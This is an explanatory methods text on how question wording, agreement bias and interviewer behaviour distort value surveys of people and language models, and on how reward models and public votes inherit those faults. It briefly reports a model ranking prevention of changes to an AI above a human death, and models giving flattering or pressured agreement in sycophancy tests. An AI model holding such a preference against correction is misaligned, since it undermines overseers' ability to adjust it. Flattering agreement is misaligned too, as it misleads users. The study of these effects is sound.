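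Zhang and colleagues also separate praise for a person's effort from endorsement of their opinion. After one student described how companies might use AI for training, the bot praised the examples and added that AI "could definitely speed up learning processes". It had thus given its own view of the benefits before it asked about downsides. The study didn't count such remarks. It found that five of the 15 students felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody seemed to be judging them. A bot might therefore reduce one source of social desirability bias while its comments on people's opinions add another.

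Human interviewers also ask leading questions, so it is fair to compare a model's questions with theirs. Guven and colleagues randomly assigned 41 university students to text-chat interviews with either a chatbot or a trained human interviewer. The interviews took about the same time, but the chatbot asked more than twice as many questions and got about 65% more text from students. The study found no difference in how specific the answers were, but with so few students it could have missed a difference of up to three-quarters of a point on a five-point scale. The chatbot used a small model with 7 billion parameters, so a stronger model might do better.

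A model that asks leading questions at the same rate as a human interviewer could still expose more people to them if it asks more questions per interview. In the study, the chatbot asked about 30 questions per interview and the human interviewers about 14. The study didn't measure leading wording, but if 4% of questions were leading in both cases, about 71% of the chatbot's interviews would contain at least one, compared with 44% of the human ones.

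Li and colleagues provide some evidence that such interviews elicit views people really hold. GPT-4 often predicted people's verdicts on new cases better from its conversation with them than from a paragraph they had written themselves. If people had only been agreeing politely with the questions, their answers should have predicted their verdicts poorly.

But a question that changed someone's mind could also lead to a good prediction, because participants gave their verdicts after the conversation. They reported that the questions raised considerations they hadn't anticipated. A researcher could look for changes of mind by comparing the verdicts of people GPT-4 had questioned with those of people who had only written a paragraph. The study had 20 to 30 people per method, so even a 25-point difference on a single case could go undetected.

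### The 81% in Anthropic's interviews

Anthropic reports that 81% of the people Claude interviewed said AI had taken a step towards the vision they had described. The published wording of the question was "Has AI ever taken a step towards that vision for you?" The words "ever" and "a step" make it easy to say yes, because one helpful afternoon would count. People answered in their own words, and Claude then sorted the answers into "AI hasn't delivered" or one of six kinds of help, which together make up the 81%. So the figure also depends on how Claude classified people whom AI had helped once and failed to help many times.

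The wording varied as well. One participant published their interview in a blog post, *anthropic research subject #80,508*. In it, Claude asked, "Can you tell me about a time" when working with AI had felt like a step toward the vision. This presupposes that there was such a time, so a person has to contradict the interviewer to answer no, whereas they can simply answer no to the published question. The 81% is reasonable evidence that most of these active Claude users could name a helpful experience, but much weaker evidence that 81% think AI is giving them what they want.

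The order of topics matters mainly for another finding, the link between each hope and the matching fear. Across five subjects, a hope and its matching fear occurred together 1.6 to 3.0 times as often as expected by chance. Anthropic cites this variation as evidence that the order can't explain everything.

The follow-ups could still have produced an uneven pattern. Anthropic's classifiers counted any subject that came up substantively in the interview, including in reply to a follow-up. If Claude often asked people who praised emotional support whether they worried about depending on it, but rarely asked people who hoped to earn money whether they worried about losing their jobs, its questions would make the link between benefit and worry look stronger for emotional support.

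Anthropic's figures show how often this would have to happen. About 16% of people mentioned emotional support as a benefit, 12% mentioned dependence as a harm, and 22% mentioned at least one of the two. About 6% must therefore have mentioned both, compared with about 2% if the two were unrelated. Let *x* be the percentage of all interviews in which both came up, but dependence did so only because Claude suggested it. Removing those mentions of dependence would leave no link if:

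6 − *x* = 0.16 × (12 − *x*)

This gives an *x* of about 4.9, so Claude would need to have suggested the worry in about four-fifths of the interviews that mentioned both, which seems unlikely. Follow-ups could have exaggerated the link, but they probably didn't create all of it.

Anthropic also points out that people who valued emotional support worried more about becoming dependent on it than about not getting it. This supports its case, because the question asked about developments "contrary to your vision or what you value", and an obvious answer would have been that they might never get the support. Still, with this many people, reversing the order for a random half would have measured the effect of order on the 81% to within about half a percentage point.

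### Coding a transcript

An audit of model-led interviews follows the same steps as a text review, but the auditor samples whole transcripts instead of single questions, because coders need to read the earlier answers to tell whether a question adds something new. The two coders should code each question before reading its reply, so that a sensible answer doesn't make a leading question look harmless.

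The examples in this table come from the published Anthropic interview:

| Code | What the coder looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New content | An idea that the person hadn't expressed | The participant recalled being "lost in a pretty bad mental space"; Claude called this "losing your sense of self" |
| Presupposition | A claim that the person has to accept in order to answer | "Can you tell me about a time" when AI felt like a step toward the vision |
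| Praise | A compliment on the answer | "That's a great example" |
| Endorsement | Agreement with the person's opinion | "you're right that there's a cultural shift needed" |
| Stacked questions | Two or more questions in one message | Seven of the ten messages with questions after the participant described a vision |
| Unchecked summary | A reading that the interviewer states without asking whether it is right | "that sense of control that's so central to your vision" |

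Coders should also record which value each addition favours, as they would in a text review. Praise may matter little if it follows every answer, but if it follows only answers that favour autonomy, people learn from it what the interviewer likes to hear. In the published interview, Claude complimented the participant in at least eight of the eleven messages that followed the description of the vision. The compliments were so regular that they probably revealed little about which answers Claude preferred, but one interview can't show whether Claude complimented people with other opinions as often.

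The summaries need particular attention because an analyst may rely on them. Claude's closing message mentioned the participant's experience of "losing yourself", a version of a phrase Claude had used earlier. A classifier given the whole transcript may count those words as the participant's.

Coders can trace each important idea back to the first person or model to mention it. Suppose a dataset labels 300 people as valuing autonomy, but the interviewer raised the idea first in 90 of those interviews. The report should give the result with and without those 90. Only reporting the result without them would go too far, because some of those people would have raised autonomy themselves.

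Tracing the idea of control through the published interview is useful, but it can't settle everything. The participant compared their ideal role to conducting an orchestra before either they or Claude used the word "control". They later said that one way of using AI always made them feel in control. Claude replied that control seemed "really important" to them, later called it central to their vision, and mentioned it again in the closing summary. Three months later, the participant wrote that they still wanted to be the conductor. An analyst might reasonably suspect that Claude supplied the emphasis on control, but in this case it seems to have matched a view the participant already held.

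### Randomising parts of the interview

Coding can show how often an interviewer leads people, but not whether this changes their answers. Comparing people who got a slanted follow-up with people who didn't is an unreliable way to find out, because the follow-up depends on what the person has already said.

Suppose that 600 out of 1,000 people favour autonomy. Responding to their remarks, the interviewer asks 70% of them a follow-up question that praises freedom, but asks it of only 30% of the others. The slanted question then goes to 420 people who favour autonomy and 120 who don't, so 78% of those who hear it favour autonomy, compared with 39% of those who don't hear it. The gap is 39 points, even though the question changed nobody's mind.

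A person's answers can influence the questions a model writes, so researchers have to randomise the topic order, the interviewer's prompt or both before the interview starts. For example, one prompt might allow compliments and summaries, while another limits the model to the person's own words and forbids comments on their opinions. If the two groups end up with different values, the interviewer's style is affecting the results. The researchers should also code a sample of transcripts from each group, since a model may not follow its prompt.

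Randomising the prompt tests a whole style of interviewing. To test one kind of follow-up, the system can write two versions of the same question, one neutral and one with the suspected fault, and pick one at random. Both versions then fit the conversation equally well, so differences in the replies must come from the wording or chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest a related safeguard, having the system check each question against the interview's rules before asking it. Both methods add delay, and long pauses had already left some participants in their study unsure whether the bot was still active.

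Researchers can also ask everyone the same few questions. In an earlier test of its interviewing tool on 1,250 professionals, Anthropic added a survey about their background and behaviour. A study of values could add three or four fixed cases, such as the fasting question. A random half of the participants would answer them before the interview and the rest afterwards. A difference between the halves would suggest that the interview had changed people's views, or at least what was on their minds. The fixed cases would also let researchers compare people whose interviews covered different subjects.

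### Asking for corrections

Barari and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no confirmation question with a list in which the chatbot's category appears as the suggested choice. This makes the alternatives visible, but people who want to save effort may still accept the suggestion. There are several other ways to check a drafted value:

| What the person sees | What it improves | What can still go wrong |
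|---|---|---|
| "You value freedom more than safety. Is that right?" | Gives the person a chance to object | Yes is the easiest answer |
| Three drafts in random order, plus "none of these" | No draft has the interviewer's backing | All three may miss the point in the same way |
| "What, if anything, should I change in this statement?" | Treats errors as normal | A tired person will say "nothing" |
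| A request to state the value in their own words before seeing a draft | Gives the person and the analyst something to compare the draft with | Takes more effort, and some people will write very little |

The three drafts are probably the best compromise for a short interview, and they should differ in substance. For the person who wanted a warning and then a free choice, one draft could stress freedom, another could stress honesty, and a third could combine the two. When each statement will guide an AI system directly, it is worth taking an extra minute to ask people for their own words first.

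Planted errors can test how well any of these formats works. Suppose that 2,000 people review a drafted value, and the system gives a random 200 of them a version with the two values swapped, so that "freedom more than safety" becomes "safety more than freedom". If 120 of the 200 object, people catch 60% of the reversals. The other 80 approve the opposite of what the interviewer understood them to say, so approval alone doesn't show that a draft is accurate.

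The same test helps to estimate how many ordinary drafts are wrong. Suppose that 5% of the remaining 1,800 people correct their draft. If they notice real errors as often as planted ones, and never change a draft that was right, the true error rate is:

0.05 / 0.60 = 8.3%

Real errors are usually subtler than a complete reversal, so people will probably miss them more often than they miss swapped drafts. Before the interview ends, the system should show the original draft to everyone who received a swapped one, so that the dataset doesn't keep a false statement that they approved.

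## When language models answer the questions

Tests on people are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried giving the questions to language models instead. They do this either as a pretest, where the model stands in for people and the aim is to learn how a question will work on them, or as a value test, where the aim is to learn what the model itself prefers.

A language model that stands in for human respondents in a pretest should react to "forbid" and "allow" as Rugg's respondents did, because otherwise the pretest would miss the effect of that choice of word. The same sensitivity is a problem when the test is of the model's own values. If the model's answers depend on which word is used, a test that uses only one of them will give a misleading result.

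### Do models react to wording as people do?

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, built 2,578 pairs of questions from Pew surveys, each pair an original and a changed version. Some changes were kinds that had shifted people's answers in earlier research, such as reversing the options or turning a choice into "Wouldn't you agree...?" Others were typing errors and scrambled letters, which people usually read without trouble. Nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation answered each version 50 times.

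No model followed the human pattern on all five biases in the study, and harmless typing errors significantly changed every model's answers. Models trained on human feedback reacted less than untuned ones to the changes that bias people, but more to the typing errors. Matching the overall spread of human opinion did not indicate that a model would react to wording as people do.

No people answered these particular pairs, which weakens the comparison. Some pairs also changed more than one thing. The example for "forbid" describes voting as "a privilege that comes with responsibilities" in one version and "a fundamental right" in the other, so a person could answer the two differently without reacting to the word "forbidden".

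Braun thought the "wouldn't you agree" items too ambiguous to measure agreement bias and ran a larger test with plainer wording. Five models classified legal texts in English, German and Polish. A neutral version offered two options, such as "Valid" or "Void". Other versions asked whether the first option was right, or whether the model agreed or disagreed that it was. In English, models answered "no" to a plain yes-or-no question 31% to 203% more often than they chose the second option in the neutral version. Braun concluded that models lean towards the word "no", whatever it means in context. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

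Braun's counts also support a different reading. In reply to "Do you disagree?", "no" means choosing the first option, but Braun compared these noes with how often the model had originally chosen the second. Compared with the first option, "no" became less common in all five models. The formula for agreement bias used earlier avoids the neutral version altogether, by adding the yeses to both questions and subtracting 100%:

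| Model (English texts) | Yes to "Do you agree?" | Yes to "Do you disagree?" | Amount over 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | 26 points |
| Mistral Small | 42% | 78% | 20 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | 28 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | 30 points |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | −2 points |

By this measure, four models leaned towards "yes" and GPT-4o hardly leaned at all. The formula can't distinguish a habit of saying yes from trouble with the word "disagree". The neutral version also always listed the same option first, so a preference for first options could explain part of the original result. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) makes the related criticism that Braun's design can't distinguish agreement from a preference for a particular word. The format clearly changed the answers, but the direction of the bias is still unclear. *Benchmarking LLM Competence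 on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) still found extreme leanings towards "yes" or "no" in newer models.

### Positions and labels

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 US census questions to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They recorded the probability each model gave to each option's label. All the models showed a substantial bias involving the label "A", even when it did not come first. When they averaged over every order of the options, the answers moved close to an even split, whatever the question.

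This undermines studies of whose opinions a model reflects. Suppose a model splits 50–50 on every question, while one group of people splits 55–45 and another splits 90–10. The model will appear to represent the first group, although its answers contain no opinion. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in other surveys too.

Census questions are about facts, so *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025), which uses 62 items from the World Values Survey, is more directly relevant to value questions. The study changed each item in ten ways: reversing the options, removing "don't know", adding or removing a middle option, adding an emotional plea, introducing three kinds of typing error, substituting synonyms, paraphrasing the whole question, and combining a paraphrase with reversed options. Nine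 models answered every version 25 times, for a total of 167,400 simulated interviews.

All nine models tended to choose an answer more often when it was listed last. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.1 8B chose an answer more than 20 times as often when it moved from first place to last. The combined change altered answers most, and a paraphrase generally altered them more than synonyms did. The two most stable models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, often reproduced their original answers exactly in over half of cases, while the smallest Llama did so in fewer than 5%. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) reports that a larger version of the study, with 18 models, found the same bias toward the last option in almost all of them.

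The paper describes the reversal in two ways. In one, the numbers stay in place and their meanings swap, so that "5" changes from "not important" to "very important". If the models received that version, a preference for the last option would look the same as a preference for high numbers. A test can separate these preferences by changing the numbers independently of the positions.

Order effects seem smaller in many recent models. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found little order effect in most of its checks, but GPT-5-mini shifted by 23 points towards the last option in a yes-or-no format and by 16 points towards the first option when it restated its view openly. Both shifts are far larger than the average order effect in Gallup's telephone surveys.

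A small effect may also mean that the model almost always gave the same answer, which left little room for the wording to change it. Kang asked a small Qwen model pairs of questions in both orders and found that its answers to 17 of 18 pairs were almost completely fixed. Suppose a change in wording divides the odds of a "yes" by three. A model that would say yes 50% of the time drops to 25%, but one that would say yes 99% of the time drops only to 97%. The second change looks harmless, even though the wording affected the odds equally in both cases. A model with fixed answers also repeats itself, so asking it the same question 100 times is very different from asking 100 people.

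### Can a model pretest clear a question for people?

Researchers can make simulated respondents more varied by giving the model a different real person's profile each time. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, did this with 37 models and the profiles of Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 questions about their work. The best model scored 0.81 for similarity to the human data, while a statistical method with no language model, fitted to other employees' answers, scored 0.82. The simulated employees also used a narrower range of answers than the real ones, and their data contained indirect effects absent from the human data.

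Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable evidence in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*. They gave GPT-4.1 the profiles and earlier answers of 1,271 people in the Baltimore area and had it answer 22 questions planned for the next survey. They registered its answers as predictions before anyone had taken that survey, so the model could not have memorised the results.

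| What the model had to rank the 22 questions by | Correlation with the human ranking | Correlation between two random halves of the human sample |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| How much answers varied | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Gap between city and county residents | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gap between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

The last column shows roughly the best that any prediction could do. The model did as well as possible on the gap between city and county but poorly on variation, which matters for finding questions that nearly everyone answers alike. Its answers could still be an early sign that almost everyone will say yes to the autonomy question.

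But Bafna and colleagues compared different questions, such as ones about windows and local businesses, not different wordings of one question. Ranking those questions is a different task from predicting whether the word "meddle" will put people off. The model's predicted averages were typically off by about 6 points on a 100-point scale, which is larger than many wording effects. Some of that error might cancel out between two versions of a question, but the study didn't test this.

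Passing a model pretest therefore doesn't show that a question is sound for human respondents. Suppose that 30 of 100 draft questions have a wording fault that matters. A simulated experiment catches half of them but, because models also react to harmless wording changes, wrongly flags 40% of the 70 sound questions. Of the 57 questions that pass, 15 (26%) are faulty, only slightly below the original 30%. These rates are invented, but nobody has measured the real ones well enough to justify more confidence in a pretest.

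A failed pretest can still be useful if it leads to a fault that a person can see. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) likewise treats the reasons models give for their answers as useful when an analyst can trace them to a concrete problem with the wording. The revision still needs checking, because experts liked Adhikari and colleagues' questions less after a simulated pilot.

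Researchers could also extend Bafna and colleagues' method by registering a model's predicted wording effects before each split-sample experiment on people. If the predictions proved accurate over many experiments, the model could help researchers choose which wordings to test first. Famous experiments such as Rugg's would be a poor test, because the models' training data probably includes accounts of them.

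### Separating values from answering habits

When the model is the subject, there is no need for it to resemble people, but its answers should reflect the content of the question. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used reversed items to check this in 56 models, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4. Leaving out random error, their model is:

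average answer to the statements = midpoint + lean + habit

average answer to the reversed items = midpoint − lean + habit

The lean is the model's position on the trait, measured from the midpoint of the scale. It equals half the difference between the model's average on the original statements and its average on their reversals. The habit is the model's tendency to favour one end of the scale, and it equals half the sum of the two averages, minus the midpoint. Suppose a model averages 4.2 on statements in favour of autonomy and 3.4 on their reversals, on a five-point scale with a midpoint of 3. Its lean is only 0.4, and its habit is 0.8. A test without reversed items would give a score of 4.2, which would look like strong support for autonomy.

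If models differ mainly in their traits, those that score high on the statements should score low on the reversals. People show this pattern, with a correlation of −0.82 for neuroticism. Across models, the correlation was +0.68, so models that scored high on the statements tended to score high on the reversals too. The share of the differences due to a habit of scoring high or low on both is (1 + correlation)/2, which gives 84% for models and 9% for people. Across five personality traits, this share ranged from 81% to 90% for models and from 9% to 16% for people.

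These shares describe differences between models. If developers train all their models towards similar personalities, even a modest habit will account for most of the remaining differences. But the habits were large enough to matter, and they pushed some models' scores up and others' down, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score wouldn't remove them. The commercial models had smaller habits than the open ones, but larger habits than the average person. Meyer and colleagues studied personality and attitudes to risk, so the figures for values could differ.

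The habits were also stable within each model, at least among similar questions. They could therefore explain the earlier finding from *GYROval*, that models kept roughly the same order when the setting changed, as easily as stable values could. Telling the two explanations apart requires a test with enough reversed items.

### Flattering answers and leading questions

Reversed items do not remove social desirability bias. A model that gives flattering answers will accept "I respect other people's choices" and reject its reversal, just as a model with a real preference would. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) tested models on personality questions, presented either singly or ten at a time. The answers became more flattering when models saw more questions at once, which makes a personality test easier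 to recognise. The effect was stronger in larger and newer models.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) tested a way to reduce this bias in nine models. Each model was given pairs of statements about different traits that were almost equally desirable, and chose which statement fitted it better. To measure the bias, the study compared the answers models gave when told to be honest with those they gave when told to make the best possible impression. The two sets differed much less with the matched pairs than with ordinary rating scales. This comparison shows how much each format lets a model exaggerate its good qualities when told to, which may be more than it does without being told. A similar test of values could pair a statement about respecting people's choices with one about protecting them from harm, provided that both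 sound equally admirable.

Leading wording can have unexpected effects on models. Parikh asked 106 of them, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, about 20 everyday decisions, such as what to name a cat. Each question had a neutral version, one ending in "right?" and one ending in "maybe?". Parikh presented each option in turn as the user's choice, so a model's own preference among the options cancels out.

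| Neutral question | Agreed, neutral | Agreed, "right?" | Agreed, "maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same, after naming both options | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71% | 54% | 75% |

On average, "right?" made models less likely to agree. With the first wording, older models tended to agree more when "right?" was added, while newer ones tended to agree less. Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less often with "right?" than with the neutral question, but 14 points more often with "maybe?". Saying "I've settled on Luna" before the neutral question raised agreement in 105 of the 106 models, so general resistance to pressure doesn't explain the drop with "right?". A reviewer who spots a leading phrase therefore can't assume it will push a model in the intended direction.

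The apparent size of the "right?" effect also depends on which question is used as the neutral baseline. It ranged from about 1 to 17 points across the three wordings, although the models were almost the same. A value test that compares a slanted question with a single "neutral" one has the same problem, so it needs several baselines. Parikh's models could answer only "yes" or "no", and a "no" might have been a refusal to judge a matter of taste.

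### Letting models answer "it depends"

Chiu and colleagues compared models' stated values with their choices in dilemmas, and the models had to choose one side in both tasks. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 24 models and added two neutral answers, "Equal Preference" and "Depends". Asked directly which of two values mattered more, models gave neutral answers between 48% and 100% of the time.

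The two rankings matched much better when only the direct questions allowed neutral answers. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell close to zero or below in many models.

Both changes occur because the rankings ignore neutral answers. In the direct questions, this removes comparisons on which the model has only a weak preference, and the strong preferences that remain agree better with its choices. In the dilemmas, it can remove nearly all comparisons. Sixteen values form 120 pairs, so if a model compares each pair once and answers "depends" 90% of the time, only 12 comparisons remain to rank them.

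Neither the figure of 0.7 nor the figure near zero settles whether the model has a consistent set of values. A forced choice can hide indecision, while a model offered a neutral option may choose it even on a question where it would act consistently. A value test should use both formats and report the share of neutral answers next to any ranking.

### Paraphrases and deployment context

Many tests of models check whether the result holds when the question is paraphrased, which may be too easy a test. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected over 1.2 million choices from five models, some between countries and some between outcomes such as saving lives or receiving money. The models faced the same choices with no stated task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

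For the country questions, the researchers compared the effect of these tasks with two smaller changes on one model, Llama 3.3 70B:

| What changed | Comparisons with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| The writing task | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| A paraphrase with the same meaning | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| The randomness setting | 8 of 150 (5%) |

Changing the randomness setting produced no more differences than expected by chance, and paraphrasing produced few. The task also affected choices about outcomes. In all five models, the broad order of outcomes stayed much the same across tasks, but the rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another typically varied by a factor of about 2.5. When the task was a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one death in six of seven world regions, compared with none when no task was stated.

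Rupprecht and colleagues found paraphrases more disruptive, but they counted any change in the spread of answers, while Trhlik and colleagues looked for significant differences in choices between countries. Neither study tested a paraphrase that deliberately favours one side. A model that answers the same way when "help with the plan" becomes "assist with the plan" might still answer differently when it becomes "go along with the plan". Trhlik and colleagues also asked every question with the options in both orders. About 80% of choices were the same in both orders, and the main country analysis kept only those, so swapping the options is still necessary even in a recent test.

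### What a value test for models should vary

These results suggest six things to vary. The examples use the earlier question about an adult who wants help with a week-long fast:

| What to vary | Versions of the fasting question | What this can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | "Should it help?" and "Should it decline?" | A habit of answering "yes" or "no" |
| Order and labels | Each option first and last, with letters and numbers assigned separately | A preference for a position or a label |
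| Answer format | A forced choice, a choice with "it depends", and a free answer | Indecision hidden by the format |
| Wording | Several plain paraphrases, plus versions that favour each side | Sensitivity to loaded terms |
| Task | The bare question, a news article, and a direct request from the person who wants to fast | A preference that holds only in some settings |
| Earlier questions | None, a question about autonomy, or one about safety | An effect of the preceding conversation |

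The last row needs testing separately for each model. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) found that a model's earlier answers can steer its later ones, and that the effect varies across models, later releases and system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). Asking each question in a new conversation avoids this effect but doesn't show how the model will behave in the middle of a long conversation.

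Testing every combination of two directions, two orders, two sets of labels, three formats, three wordings, three tasks and three preceding questions would require 648 versions of each question. Testing 20 random combinations for each of 100 questions would require only 2,000 answers and could still give an estimate of the average effect of each change. It would give little information about any single question, so important questions need more versions.

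The report on such a test should give the range of results as well as the average. If a model helps with the fast in 90% of versions when a user asks directly but in 30% when it writes a news article, an average of 60% describes neither situation. A developer who wants to know how an assistant will treat users should give most weight to the results from direct requests. If the answer changes with the labels or the order of the options, the test hasn't shown that the model has a preference on that question.

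### When one model family writes and answers the items

Sometimes the same family of models both writes and answers the questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the dilemmas in *Mind the Gap*, and Claude models were among those that answered them. Rupprecht and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Flash to write paraphrases, which they checked by hand, and then tested Gemini 1.5 Pro. Neither study was designed to test whether this overlap biased the results.

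The evidence on a family effect is weak. Gemini 1.5 Pro was unusually stable, but so was Llama 3.3 70B, which comes from another company, so model size could explain the stability equally well. In the Anthropic collection discussed earlier, results from human-written and model-written questions differed by 23 points for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and 14 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5. A family effect would produce this pattern, but the comparison covers only two models and uses a question set with inverted answer keys and unequal topics.

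A family effect could plausibly arise in two ways, though both are conjecture. Related models may have learned the same associations, so the model that writes a question and the model that answers it would treat the same words as neutral. If both interpreted "autonomy" as privacy, for example, a pretest might miss a confusion that is common among people. A newer model may also have been trained on the published dilemmas.

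Researchers could test it by having two families write questions to the same brief and having both answer all of them. These invented figures show how often each family chose autonomy:

| | Family A answers | Family B answers |
|---|---|---|
| Family A wrote the questions | 70% | 60% |
| Family B wrote the questions | 58% | 56% |

Family A's rate of choosing autonomy was 10 points higher than Family B's on questions Family A wrote, and 2 points higher on questions Family B wrote. The 8-point difference between these gaps is the family effect. It can't show which set of questions is closer to neutral, and a slant that both families share would not appear in it. Adding questions by human writers would help with both problems.

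Such a test needs many questions. If the gap between the two families varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 20 points, the family effect has a standard error of 2.8 points with 100 questions from each writer, which is small enough to reliably detect an effect of about 8 points. An easier precaution for a value test with several writers is to report each family's results with and without the questions it wrote. That isn't possible for the dilemmas in *Mind the Gap*, because a single model wrote them all.

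## How wording faults distort a value dataset and what can be corrected

A wording fault that survives review and testing affects the answers and every percentage, ranking or model built on them. The examples of agreement bias below are hypothetical. As before, a share *a* of people agree with anything, and a share *p* of the rest accept the statement. Most of the examples set *a* at 20%, twice the usual size Braun cites, to make the effects easy to see.

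### One bias, several distortions

Suppose people are evenly split on the statement "An AI system should put a person's freedom ahead of their safety." If *a* is 20%, 60% will agree, made up of the 20% who agree with anything and half of the other 80%. If the survey swaps "freedom" and "safety", 60% will agree with that version too. A researcher who used only one version would report a clear majority for whichever value it put first.

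Now suppose that two groups are both evenly split, but 5% of one group and 20% of the other agree out of habit. The first group will show 52.5% support and the second 60%. The difference of 7.5 points comes entirely from the habit. For any level of real support that the groups share, the false gap is:

gap = (*a*₂ − *a*₁)(1 − *p*)

It would be 13.5 points for a statement that only 10% accept, and 1.5 points for one that 90% accept. Groups seem to differ in this way. *Clusters of cultures* (Van Vlimmeren, Moors and Gelissen, 2016) cites research that found more agreement bias in Spain, Italy and Greece than in Germany, France and England.

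Agreement bias also creates correlations between unrelated answers. Take two evenly split statements on separate subjects, with *a* at 20%. The habitual agreers say yes to both, and so do a quarter of the other 80%, by chance. That makes 40% in all. If the two answers were independent, the figure would be 60% of 60%, or 36%. The extra 4 points are the covariance, and dividing them by the variance of either answer (0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24) gives a correlation of 0.17. The general formula is:

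correlation = *a* / (1 + *a*)

The same habit can hide a real conflict. If the correlation between two evenly split statements is *r* among people who answer by content, it will be (*r* + *a*)/(1 + *a*) in the whole sample. With *a* at 20%, a real correlation of −0.2 between valuing autonomy and valuing obedience would be measured as zero.

Agreement bias seems to have caused a similar distortion in the European Values Study. Van Vlimmeren and her colleagues analysed 15 statements about family life and gender roles, using answers from 64,602 people in 47 countries. In 31 mostly eastern and southern countries, the correlation between the two subjects was 0.55 in a statistical model that ignored agreement bias, but 0.11 in one that allowed for it. The first model apparently treated the habit of agreeing as an opinion, because all but one of its statements pointed in the same direction, although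 some were traditional and others modern.

Rankings are safer if every value has the same kind of statements and the same *a*. Suppose real support is 55% for safety and 50% for autonomy. With *a* at 20% and no reversed items, measured support would be 64% and 60%, still in the right order. But if only the safety items form a balanced set, safety falls to 54% and autonomy ranks first. This could easily happen in a dataset that combines an established scale with a model's new statements.

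### From answers to a trained model

Training can turn a modest bias into a large one. The preference training mentioned earlier, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), relies on a reward model, a second model that learns to predict how people will judge a response. According to Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, reward models are usually trained to predict the majority label. If a developer did this with the freedom statement, 60% agreement would become a plain "yes". An evenly split population would look unanimous, and the swapped statement would have produced the opposite label.

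Ghafouri and colleagues also found that wording affects ratings used in this kind of research. In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers identified three pairs of requests with roughly the same meaning. In 16.7% of cases, a person's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and ignore the alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels and suppress the automatic shutdown. This evidence comes from only three pairs, and the wording varied in the requests rather than in the question people answered about them. Still, a model trained on these ratings could learn to react to phrasing that has little to do with harm.

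The less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, so the inconsistency did not mostly cancel out, as random inconsistency would. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests.

That doesn't show the new verdicts are better. A person who rates nearly everything at 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may favour people who see harm in almost everything. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters improves a trained reward model.

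### Where faults could enter a public vote

Some developers use people's answers to choose a model's principles instead of training on each answer. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to follow principles that members of the American public had proposed and voted on. People wrote the statements, so the project is not evidence about model-written questions. But the same faults could affect votes on statements, and we can see from the project's unusually detailed records where they could have entered.

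The 1,002 participants voted "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure" on statements about how a chatbot should behave. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, and participants could add their own after voting on at least 30. After moderation, 275 statements remained. The researchers then sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to their votes and gave each statement a consensus score:

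consensus score = share agreeing in the first group × share agreeing in the second

They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own list. This put the cutoff at 0.723, which a statement would reach with 85% agreement in each group.

Since every vote was a response to an assertion, some people may have agreed out of habit. If *a* was 20% in both groups, 81% real support would have been enough to reach 85%. This alone might have changed little, because the researchers chose statements by rank, and a similar rise in every score would mostly preserve the order. The greater risk is that some statements encourage more habitual agreement than others. These invented figures show what could happen:

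| Statement | Real support in each group | *a* | Share who agree | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 84% | 5% | 84.8% | 0.719 |
| Vague | 82% | 20% | 85.6% | 0.733 |

The concrete statement has more real support, but it fails the cutoff while the vague one passes. The median score in the actual vote was 0.70, so many statements may have been close enough to the cutoff for wording to change whether they passed.

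Multiplying the two shares protects the smaller group, because a statement that either group dislikes gets a low score. Agreement bias weakens that protection. Suppose one statement has 78% real support in both groups, and another has 100% in one and 60% in the other. Their scores should be 0.61 and 0.60, but with *a* at 20%, both would score 0.68.

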